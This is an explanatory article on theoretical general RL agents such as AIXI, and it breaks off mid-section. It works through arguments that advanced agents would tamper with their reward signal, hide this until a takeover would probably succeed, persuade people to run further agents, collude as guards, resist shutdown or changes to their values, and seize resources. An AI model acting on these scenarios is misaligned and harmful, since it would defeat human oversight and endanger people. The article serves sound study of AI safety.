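# The expected behaviour of generally intelligent artificial agents, and how to design agents that act safely

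## What is a general reinforcement-learning agent, and how can theory predict its behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. After each action, the environment (everything that responds to the agent's actions) returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to maximise the total reward. A general agent can do this in a very wide range of environments, including many that its designers never thought of.

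In 2000, long before anyone could hope to build such an agent, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described one mathematically. His idealised agent, AIXI, learns and plans as well as any agent could, by a precise definition he gave. Hutter, Michael K. Cohen and others have since used AIXI and related agents to work out what a very capable agent would do, given its objective, and how to design one that behaves safely.

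In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) gave two reasons to study the safety of generally intelligent machines before anyone knows how to build them. People can prepare for such machines just as cities put up earthquake-proof buildings, without knowing that an earthquake will come, and the machines are scientifically interesting in any case. The three authors granted that people could then only guess at the algorithms, but argued that some abstract predictions were still possible. Those predictions start from a very small formalism.

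### Actions, rewards and the planning horizon

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. Much of the textbook theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the environment's current state and the agent's current action. The general theory drops that assumption, so an environment may change gradually over the years, or contain people who remember what the agent did to them ten thousand steps ago.

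Comparing two policies takes a single number for each. That number is the policy's value: the reward it can expect to collect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

V = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything the policy and the environment might do, given the history. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. The factor 1 − γ in front is there only to keep V between 0 and 1.

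The discount factor γ sets the planning horizon, which is how far into the future the agent counts reward when it chooses an action. Any positive γ gives some weight to every future reward, so Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an effective horizon as the number of steps after which all the remaining rewards together can change the value by no more than a small amount η. With geometric discounting, this is the smallest H for which γᴴ ≤ η. If η is 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9, 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 steps for γ = 0.999.

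An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, and researchers call it myopic. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen accepts that ordinary supervised learning, such as training a program to label pictures, fits this description. The program is rewarded for a correct label immediately, and nothing afterwards matters.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that when a task has no fixed end, no trade-off between near and distant reward is uniquely optimal, so the designer has to choose the discount factor γ. Much of the agent's behaviour depends on that choice.

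### Planning with and without the rules

Some agents are given the rules of their environment and do not have to learn them. A chess program has the rules in its code, so it can work out what follows from any move without having tried it, but it still needs a good way to search. Cohen prefers to call this optimal control rather than reinforcement learning, though he treats AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a borderline case, because the rules of Go do not determine the opponent's next move. DeepMind handled this by having the program play against itself.

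No one can give an agent an exact model of the real world, so an agent that runs a business or a laboratory has to learn from experience what its actions do. An action that earns little reward can therefore be worth taking for the information it provides. The agent must also learn what the reward depends on, since that too is part of the unknown environment. Past experience usually fits more than one answer, and this ambiguity is the starting point for arguments about reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward.

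### AIXI, step by step

In decision theory, an agent that knows the probabilities of outcomes should take the action with the highest expected value. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends this rule to unknown probabilities by using a universal prior in their place.

The agent starts with a list of world-models, each a hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. AIXI's list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, whether deterministic or random. If physics is computable, as most researchers suppose, the list includes the real world.

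Each model needs a starting weight, or prior. AIXI takes its prior from Ray Solomonoff, who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. A world-model whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, mention an equivalent way to define the probability that Solomonoff's method assigns to a plain sequence. It is the chance that a universal computer running a program of random bits produces output that begins with that sequence.

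At each step the agent predicts by averaging all the models, each with its current weight. Write h for the history, a for the action, e for the observation and reward together, ν for a world-model and w(ν) for its current weight. The average, known as a Bayesian mixture, is

ξ(e | h, a) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) · ν(e | h, a)

When e arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability which that model had given to e, and divides by the probability which the mixture had given to it:

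new w(ν) = w(ν) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

Models that predicted well gain weight relative to the others. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the mixture. For a task with a fixed end, the calculation works backwards from the last step, using the highest value among the agent's possible actions and the average value over the environment's possible responses.

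An example with two world-models shows how this works. An agent has two buttons and may press twice. The steady button always gives a reward of 0.3. The risky button gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of getting 1 is 0.9 under model A and 0.1 under model B. B's program is two bits shorter than A's, so B starts with four times the weight (0.8 versus 0.2).

On the first press, the risky button has an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is less than the steady button's 0.3, so a myopic agent presses the steady button. Both models predict the same reward for that button, so the agent learns nothing from pressing it and would keep choosing it however many presses it had.

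An agent that counts both presses equally will experiment by pressing the risky button first, because the result can improve its second choice. If it receives 1, which has a probability of 0.26 under the mixture, Bayes' rule raises A's weight from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the risky button's expected reward rises to about 0.65. If it receives 0, which has a probability of 0.74, A's weight drops to about 0.03 and the steady button is better for the second press. Starting with the risky button therefore gives an expected total reward of 0.26 + 0.26 × 0.65 + 0.74 × 0.3, or about 0.65, while the best plan that starts with the steady button gives 0.6. The agent would experiment as long as the second reward counted for more than about 43 per cent of the first.

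The experiment is worthwhile because its result may change the agent's next choice, not because this program rewards curiosity. An agent of this kind stops experimenting once further results would not change its choices.

If the mixture gives the true environment any weight above zero, the agent's predictions converge on the truth along the history it actually experiences. Meulemans and colleagues trace this theorem to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962. They add that the total prediction loss has an upper bound proportional to the logarithm of one over the true model's prior weight. Under Solomonoff's prior, that logarithm is the length of the model's program. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. Shane Legg and Hutter turned that average into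 a measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the highest score by definition.

AIXI does not perform best in every environment. Convergence applies only to what the agent observes, so an agent that stops experimenting too soon may never discover what it is missing. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result of Lattimore and Hutter that applies to every agent that never acts at random, including AIXI. For any such agent and any margin smaller than a quarter of the reward scale, there is an environment in which the agent's value does not stay within that margin of the best possible value.

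### Behaviour without a blueprint

AIXI is a definition, and a real agent will choose its actions by some other method. The reason to expect similar behaviour is that both pursue the same objective. Suppose that in some environment, every policy with a value above 0.95 involves getting a certain key. Then any agent that achieves a value above 0.95 gets the key, whether it planned with an explicit world-model or learned to do so by trial and error. To predict this, an observer needs to know how well the agent performs and what the high-value policies have in common, but not how the agent thinks.

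The same goes for plans that the designers would hate. A search for high reward selects plans by their reward, whether or not the designers intended them. Cohen and colleagues recall a simulated humanoid that developed absurd gaits when rewarded for walking, and agents that scored well by exploiting errors in their simulator. Asked in the Hear This Idea interview how an advanced agent would come to plan rationally, Cohen replied that the process hardly matters. A designer could write the planner explicitly, he said, or "stumble through policy space until you found it".

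Kim and Lee give this point some mathematical support. Every earlier agent with a proof of optimality in general environments used an explicit world-model, but their agent, AIQI, does not. For each action it could take now, AIQI keeps a Bayesian mixture over predictions of its own return, meaning the discounted reward over the next H steps. It usually picks the action with the highest predicted return and occasionally acts at random. It never simulates the environment or searches ahead, yet with suitable settings its value in the long run comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. An inspector who found no plan inside AIQI would therefore learn very little about its eventual behaviour.

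The proof requires AIQI's mixture to include the true distribution of returns that its own behaviour produces. The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite experience, and does not establish how long the agent takes to get close to that limit.

The wider argument also assumes that the agent is good at finding high-value plans and weighs uncertainty rationally, which may not be true. Cohen lists rational planning as an assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it. He expects ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to avoid this.

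Eric Drexler, whose view Everitt and colleagues report, has a more basic doubt: highly capable AI need not be an agent at all. An increasingly automated research process of specialised tools could surpass people without any part of it pursuing a long-term goal. Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern worry that the incentive to give such tools more general abilities would be too strong, and Everitt and colleagues add that a collection of tools may act as an agent even if no single tool does. Drexler's point narrows the range of machines the theory applies to, but it does not affect the reasoning about long-term planning agents. Developers have since put a good deal of effort into building agents by reinforcement learning.

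### What the ideal leaves out

No computer can run AIXI. Approximations improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each further step in intelligence. AIXI is also assumed to have unlimited computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that an environment with a short description may take an enormous amount of computation to predict. A real agent saves effort by doing such work once and keeping the result, which can give it reasons, which AIXI would lack, to build and store things.

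A harder problem is that AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be overwritten by anything in the game. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such a player, Alexei, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Emmy is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and she can alter herself. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but any machine that people build will be in Emmy's position. AIXI's hypotheses also exclude AIXI itself, because they include only computable environments and AIXI is not computable.

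This makes predictions about how an agent like AIXI would treat changes to itself less reliable than predictions about how it would treat its sensors. AIXI has world-models that include cameras, cables and engineers, which are ordinary parts of an environment, but it has none in which an event in the world rewrites AIXI's own policy.

An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct version, which applies Solomonoff's distribution to actions and percepts as one sequence. It can fail even in a very simple environment, where the reward copies the agent's last action. For certain action sequences, the probability that the agent assigns to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero, though it is unknown whether the agent would ever choose those sequences. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes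 this problem in deterministic environments.

Other repairs rely on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves query the device. An agent with access to this oracle can include itself among its hypotheses without contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives the agent and its environment the same oracle, and applies it to Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces planning with a model of its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues go further, with agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent. These agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

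Embedding changes what counts as a rational choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A standard agent betrays an exact copy of itself, while an embedded agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice.

Agents that predict themselves can be wrong about actions they never take. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) notes that the stable outcomes defined by Meulemans and colleagues do not constrain an agent's beliefs about such actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by distinguishing models of the environment, models of the agent and models of the two together. In its example, predicting the environment under every possible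 course of action takes infinitely many internal states, while predicting the same environment joined to one simple controller takes only finitely many. A compact model of the joint system may therefore predict the usual run of events perfectly but contain no information about what would happen if the agent did something new.

None of these frameworks has yet become a practical algorithm for a general agent. Wyeth and Hutter rate the reflective-oracle approach highly but point out that its agent still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how the agent would handle self-improvement.

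### Language models as reinforcement-learning agents

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its training is surprisingly similar in outline to the ideal. Genewein and colleagues view learning to predict text from the whole internet as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction. Developers then train the predictor further with rewards, and usually penalise it for straying too far from the original predictor, which serves as its base policy. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were agents of this kind.

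AIXI and language-model agents combine these two parts differently. AIXI uses its predictor to look ahead and compare futures. Meulemans and colleagues explain that in the standard training of language-model agents, the predictor is only the starting point for the policy, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. No step of this procedure requires the model to forecast the results of its actions. The trained network may still do something like planning internally, but Genewein and colleagues consider how much it does so an open question. AIQI shows that the lack of an explicit planner is a poor reason to expect an agent to behave differently in the end, but AIQI has exact Bayesian inference and learns over a single unbroken life.

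A language model typically trains on many separate tasks, and its rewards normally stop when training stops. Cohen notes that ChatGPT's developers supply its rewards beforehand and that users cannot enter rewards as they use it. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning and robust planning among the practical weaknesses of current models. A model that kept learning from reward while it worked on projects lasting months would be much closer to AIXI.

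## Would an advanced agent take control of its own reward?

An agent in an unknown environment has to work out what its reward depends on, and its past experience usually fits more than one answer. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably conclude that its reward comes from a physical signal, take control of that signal and use the world's resources to guard it. The argument rests on six assumptions and applies even if the designers chose exactly the right goal.

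### The box and the camera

One thought experiment assumes that the problem of measuring what people care about is solved. Suppose a magic box has a screen that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The obvious way to use the box is to build an agent that makes the number go up. The designers point a camera at the screen, and a program reads the digits in the picture and gives the result to the agent as its reward.

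As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, at least two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The names refer to distance from the agent's own computation. Other models that fit equate the reward with the number at another point between the box and the agent, such as the number sent down the wire from the digit reader.

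An agent that acted on the distal model would do what the designers hoped, because it could raise the number on the box only by improving the world. An agent that acted on the proximal model could instead get full reward by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

The same two models arise when no magic is involved. If a person types in how satisfied they are, reward depends on the person's satisfaction in the distal model and on what the computer receives in the proximal model. Reward always reaches the agent through some physical process, so there is always a proximal model. For this reason Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which researchers use for agents that exploit loopholes in a stated goal. He told the Hear This Idea interviewers that the term suggests a more careful statement of the goal would solve the problem.

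As a remedy, one interviewer proposed putting the paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings do not count. Cohen answered that this message would also be a physical signal. If the designers press a button to cancel the false readings, all the evidence fits a new proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera records unless someone has pressed the button. This model is slightly more complicated than the old one. Cohen thought it worth investigating whether designers could use such tricks to make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never take it seriously.

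### What the test is worth

More ordinary experience does not help the agent choose between the models. Under Bayes' rule, two models that always give the same probabilities keep the same ratio of weights. If the proximal model's program is k bits longer than the distal model's, its weight stays at 2^(−k) times the distal model's.

That ratio can change only through an event on which the models disagree, such as the box showing 0.6 while the sheet of paper shows 1. The distal model then predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent would receive 1, because the camera actually supplies its reward.

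Whether the test is worth running depends on the horizon. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 at every step under both models, and that control of the camera would earn 1 at every step if the proximal model is right. Suppose also that the test costs the agent the whole of one step's reward, which is a harsh assumption. Let p be the weight of the proximal model and H the number of steps left after the test. The agent gives up 0.6 to run the test, and with probability p it gains an extra 0.4 at each later step. The test pays if

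0.4 × p × H > 0.6, or H > 1.5 / p

At a weight of 0.01, the agent needs more than 150 further steps for the test to be worth running. For an agent that discounts the future, γ / (1 − γ) replaces H. This value is 99 when γ = 0.99, so the agent would leave the camera alone, and 999 when γ = 0.999, so it would run the test.

The same formula shows how strong a preference for the intended goal would have to be. If the proximal model is ten bits longer than the distal model, the test becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about 1,500 steps. Each extra bit doubles that horizon. At one step a second, it is about eighteen days (1.6 million steps) for twenty bits and more than 50,000 years for forty. A mild preference for the distal model therefore gives little protection against an agent that plans far ahead.

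### The six assumptions

Cohen revisited the assumptions in a follow-up essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and gave deliberately optimistic odds that each one fails. These odds apply to agents that are capable enough to take over the world and whose builders make no effort to avoid the assumptions. An inductive bias, in the third row, is an agent's preference among hypotheses before it sees any evidence.

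| Assumption | Cohen's odds of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent does "at least human-level hypothesis generation" about how its unknown environment works. | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. An agent that plans under uncertainty is "likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning", and to act rationally on that understanding. | 40% that it fails for at least 40% of agents |
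| 3. The agent is "not likely to have a large inductive bias" against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. | 25% that it fails for at least 35% of agents |
| 4. The cost of experiments that separate the two models is "small according to both". | 30% that it fails for at least 30% of agents |
| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is "probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space". | 15% that it fails for at least 10% of agents |
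| 6. The agent can probably "beat a suboptimal agent in a game", provided that winning is possible. | 5% that it fails for at least 1% of agents |

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that treats depression better than people do. Such an agent would need to guess at the causes of a patient's illness at least as well as a human therapist does. A critic may accept this and still doubt that the agent would form hypotheses about its own reward. That doubt is central to Alex Turner's objection, discussed later in this section.

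An advanced agent would not necessarily experiment rationally. Cohen gives the counterexample of a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts and so avoids novel experiments. Agents that stay close to an imitation of people may also be exceptions, and developers already build such agents for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Cohen expects this approach to become much less useful once reinforcement learning outperforms people generally.

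The assumption about bias clearly fails for a chess program. The hypothesis that the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward is far simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer that simulates chess on it and a memory cell that records the wins. A rational chess agent would not use any moves to test the longer hypothesis, and it is hard to imagine how pawn moves could test it. Some economically useful work is like chess in this respect. For example, DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched a small mathematical space for faster ways to multiply matrices and did not need a model of the world.

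Cohen thinks such cases will matter less as agents improve. At present, people have to notice that a toy problem has a useful solution, but a very advanced agent could find toy problems itself, so its owners would have little reason to confine it to one. Once an agent's work requires it to understand cameras and computers, the proximal model takes few extra bits to describe. He adds that an agent that rejected reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be dogmatic, and that dogmatism generally leads to incompetence.

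The point about dogmatism is weaker than the point about simplicity. An agent could ignore the proximal model and still consider every other hypothesis. It would do no worse on any task where nobody has interfered with the signal, because the two models agree on those tasks, so becoming competent at the work its designers set would not remove this bias. The assumption therefore depends on which hypotheses are simple for real learning systems, and comparing imaginary programs gives only weak evidence about that.

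Cohen observes that an experiment must sacrifice a lot of reward only if there is no way to run it that sacrifices little, which is a bold claim to make about an inventive agent. One way to make every experiment a large sacrifice is to give the agent a short horizon. The risk of discovery could have the same effect, because Cohen expects people to switch off an agent that they catch interfering with its reward, and the agent could then lose all its future reward. It would need to run a test that nobody notices, or learn by accident what the test would have shown.

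An accident may be enough to distinguish the two models, without the agent doing anything suspicious. Suppose a smear on the lens makes a 6 look like an 8, and the agent knows this from other evidence. The distal model then predicts a reward of 6, and the proximal model predicts 8. If the reward is 8, a distal model that allowed for misreadings with a probability of one in a thousand would not be ruled out, but it would lose about ten bits of its advantage.

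Cohen's essay acknowledges that the argument also assumes the agent can test which model is right. Suppose that an agent stops receiving rewards, knows this, and tries to maximise the rewards that it would have received. It can never find out which model is right, so it maximises the average of the rewards under the two models, weighted by the models' probabilities. Since reward lies between 0 and 1 under both models, neither one swamps the other. A capable enough agent would put a 1 in front of the camera and use vast resources both to guard it and to raise the number on the box. Cohen justifies leaving out the assumption by treating an impossible experiment as one of infinite cost.

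The assumption about a rich action space puts the burden of proof on those who say that the agent cannot take over. Failure to prove a feat impossible is better evidence than usual that it is possible here, because the agent needs only one route among a huge number. An agent that can only send text to people might persuade one of them to run a program containing a second agent, which completes the takeover. Cohen allows that physical confinement could defeat the assumption if the agent is shut in with the person who rewards it and counts only the reward it gets before the door opens.

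Cohen reserves the term "dangerously advanced" for an AI that could take over the world if it tried, so the claim that such an agent would beat weaker opponents is hard to dispute. The open question is whether anyone will build one. He does not expect an agent of human ability to pose this danger, except by helping to create more advanced agents. In the interview, he said the necessary advances could plausibly take another eighty years, though he did not think this particularly likely.

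### From the camera to the food supply

If an agent that has confirmed the proximal model held up its sheet of paper at once, people would notice and shut it down. The interviewers suggested that the agent might find it easier to edit its own memory so that the stored reward was always 1. Cohen replied that the agent would still run the same risk of being shut down the next day. To collect full reward for a long time, the agent must also make sure nobody can interfere, and until then it has reason to avoid doing anything that looks wrong.

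Suppose a successful takeover would give the agent a reward of 1 per step, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If honest work yields 0.6 per step, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If honest work yields 0.95, the chance must be above 95 per cent. Generous rewards for honest work therefore give the agent a reason to wait, but they do not remove the incentive to take over, because an agent with a long horizon can wait until its chances are good enough.

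After a successful takeover, the reward is already at its maximum, and the agent can improve only the probability that it stays there. Cohen gives the example of raising the probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If the agent would lose all of that reward by failing, this improvement is worth about eleven months of full reward. People feel that spending energy is bad in itself, but the agent's objective has no penalty for it, and Cohen says it is unclear how a designer would add one.

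The agent could always use more energy to reduce some risk to the camera, whether from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. In an article on Startup Daily, the researchers concluded that humanity would have to compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would then have no energy left for growing food.

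This extreme conclusion holds only if the agent gives enough weight to reward in the very distant future. For an agent with γ = 0.999 that acts once a second, reward more than about 77 minutes away makes up only 1 per cent of the discounted total, so asteroid defences are useless to it. Gathering more resources must also not create new risks for the agent. Fighting people for the last of the energy might create such risks, unless the agent is so much stronger than they are that the fight is safe.

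Cohen argues that an advanced agent used as a guard would also take control of its own reward if it could, provided it was much more capable than people. The strongest agent could offer to run a program that secures full reward for all the agents, and the guards would only have to keep quiet. Two equally strong agents would have similar reasons to cooperate, since a system that deflects comets protects both. Designers could instead give one agent a high reward whenever another gets a low one, but Cohen considers this unstable, because the first agent to gain an advantage would probably keep it. His argument depends on the guards meeting the same six assumptions, so it does not cover guards of a different design.

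In the essay, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more if people deploy generally intelligent machines by 2070. He adds up the probabilities of the ways to survive, treating them as mutually exclusive, and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. He allows 48 per cent for laws or other human action that stops dangerous agents, 3 per cent for universal caution without laws, and 10 per cent for every careless developer's agent happening to break at least one assumption. Much of the total therefore depends on his judgement of governments, which the theory of agents does not cover.

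### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered agents modelled on AIXI that could rewrite their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The agent supplies a program, and the box uses it to turn the real observations into what the agent receives. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

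Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they try to maximise. The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. To show when it would do this, let P be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and let r be its average reward from honest behaviour where the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest behaviour is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, because the reward cannot exceed 1 even in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

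P > 1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.6, the threshold is about 71 per cent, assuming that an honest agent would get perfect reward wherever there is no box. That assumption favours honesty. If the honest agent would get 0.6 there too, any probability above 60 per cent is enough.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations match a goal written into its code, and the utility halves with every step of delay. It uses the box to fake those observations if that is faster than achieving the goal. If faking them takes five steps and achieving the goal takes ten, the box is worth using when its chance of working is above about 3 per cent. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for each correct forecast of its next input, uses the box to make its inputs monotonous and therefore easy to predict.

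Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It aims to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their result suggests that whether an agent tampers with its inputs depends on what it values. The other three agents value something about their inputs, which they can get from the box without the rest of the world.

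Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by placing each agent's code inside the environment, which could alter it. In a simple case they considered, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" agent that has the box output zeros. An ideal reinforcement-learning agent then receives full reward exactly when its original code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. It can falsify its reward without changing its other observations, so it can keep watching for danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their real observations to use the box, which makes it harder for them to detect danger.

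In the 2011 work, the agent was given a delusion box, and the rest of the environment could not see the program it put there. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne explain how an agent could find an equivalent in ordinary equipment, and they add people who would object. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already argued that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in its own reward.

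### Does training by reward produce an agent that pursues reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the assumption these arguments usually start from, that reinforcement learning generally produces reward optimisers. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and would also reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his view, reward is a signal that changes the agent during training, and a trained agent need not care about it.

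Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active beforehand, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but it would judge that plan by its existing aims, which concern rubbish. It would predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, so it would decide not to. Turner thinks most people avoid drugs that hijack the brain's reward system for a similar reason.

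Turner argues that selecting for reward in training need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things as strongly as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, but few people make this their aim. Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but under conditions that real agents do not meet. For example, the agent must try every action, and a real agent that did so even once would soon destroy itself.

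Cohen interprets the claim that a program "just wants to win at chess" to mean that the program is certain of the distal model. He agrees that such agents can exist, but disputes that a broadly capable agent would have a bias large enough to make it so certain.

To show that general success requires the pursuit of reward, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can do well only if it uses the first few plays of each game to find out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. His critics replied on Twitter that people start with expectations about what counts as success and revise them for each game. Cohen thinks this describes the same procedure. He argues that an agent with a strategy for mastering new games quickly would try that strategy elsewhere and find that it works.

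He answers the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and can test a policy only on real people in real situations. A learning algorithm with a world-model can also test policies in imagined situations and correct them before using them. Sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them, but an algorithm that knew about them could train a policy for a world that contains them.

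On drugs and pleasure, he denies that people are pure reinforcement learners. Many people remember feeling sexual attraction before any experience that could have rewarded it, so some human motives must be innate. This weakens Turner's analogy with people but gives no positive reason to expect artificial agents to pursue reward.

Cohen's critics have a good answer to the video-game example. The example shows that a capable agent must treat some observations as evidence about its goal, but a player can learn the rules of a game from the score without wanting to alter the display. Cohen would say that a rational agent has to find out whether the display itself is what counts, but an agent will care about that only if it already chooses its actions by the reward they would bring.

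The disagreement is therefore about how the agent selects its actions and what its training covered. If the camera was out of reach in every training episode, a policy that would tamper with it earned the same reward as one that never would. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when high reward follows them, so they cannot reinforce an action that the agent never performed or imagined. But an agent that plans by comparing predicted rewards may tamper the first time it can, because its world-model predicts that tampering will yield more reward.

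Turner accepts this for the ideal case, writing that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" (seize its own reward signal) unless it has something like a constant reward. He doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI. In September 2023 he added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy without using a world-model to plan. The later forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones.

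Language models complicate Turner's case. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, but by then the models have already learned a great deal about reward from text. Turner argued that an agent would develop other aims first, because early in training it would have no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen. His 2022 essay did not analyse the effect of learning from text, and he has since given up this argument for language models. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not make them agents that chiefly pursue the reward signal.

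Even an agent that doesn't care about reward might seize the button. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who thought that a trained AI would probably want control of the button, if only to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values. Pope called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, and the motive would apply to the rubbish-collecting robot as much as to an agent that wanted reward.

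## Would most goals lead an agent to acquire resources and power?

A robot that cares only about rubbish might seize its reward button to stop people from changing its aims. An agent that wanted to cure a disease or prove a theorem could have the same motive, because keeping its aims, staying switched on and having plenty of resources would help with either goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals, which are things they pursue because they help achieve their final goals. Unlike the argument from ambiguous rewards, this claim does not depend on the agent caring about reward.

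Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A system could therefore be harmful even if its designer gave it a harmless goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its standard form in 2012. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) lists his examples as survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also held that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. He concluded that catastrophe was the default outcome of building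 a superintelligent machine, since even one whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would have a use for unlimited resources and a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

Sceptics replied that this claim attributes human ambition to machines. Both sides argued from intuition at first. Researchers later modelled the claim mathematically, and most of the resulting theorems build on one definition of power.

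### A definition of power

Alex Turner, who doubts that training generally produces reward optimisers, had earlier led a formal study of optimal policies, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper models an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see which state it is in and each state carries a reward. It holds the environment fixed and varies the rewards, so that each reward function represents a different goal, and examines what the best policies for most of these goals have in common.

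They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

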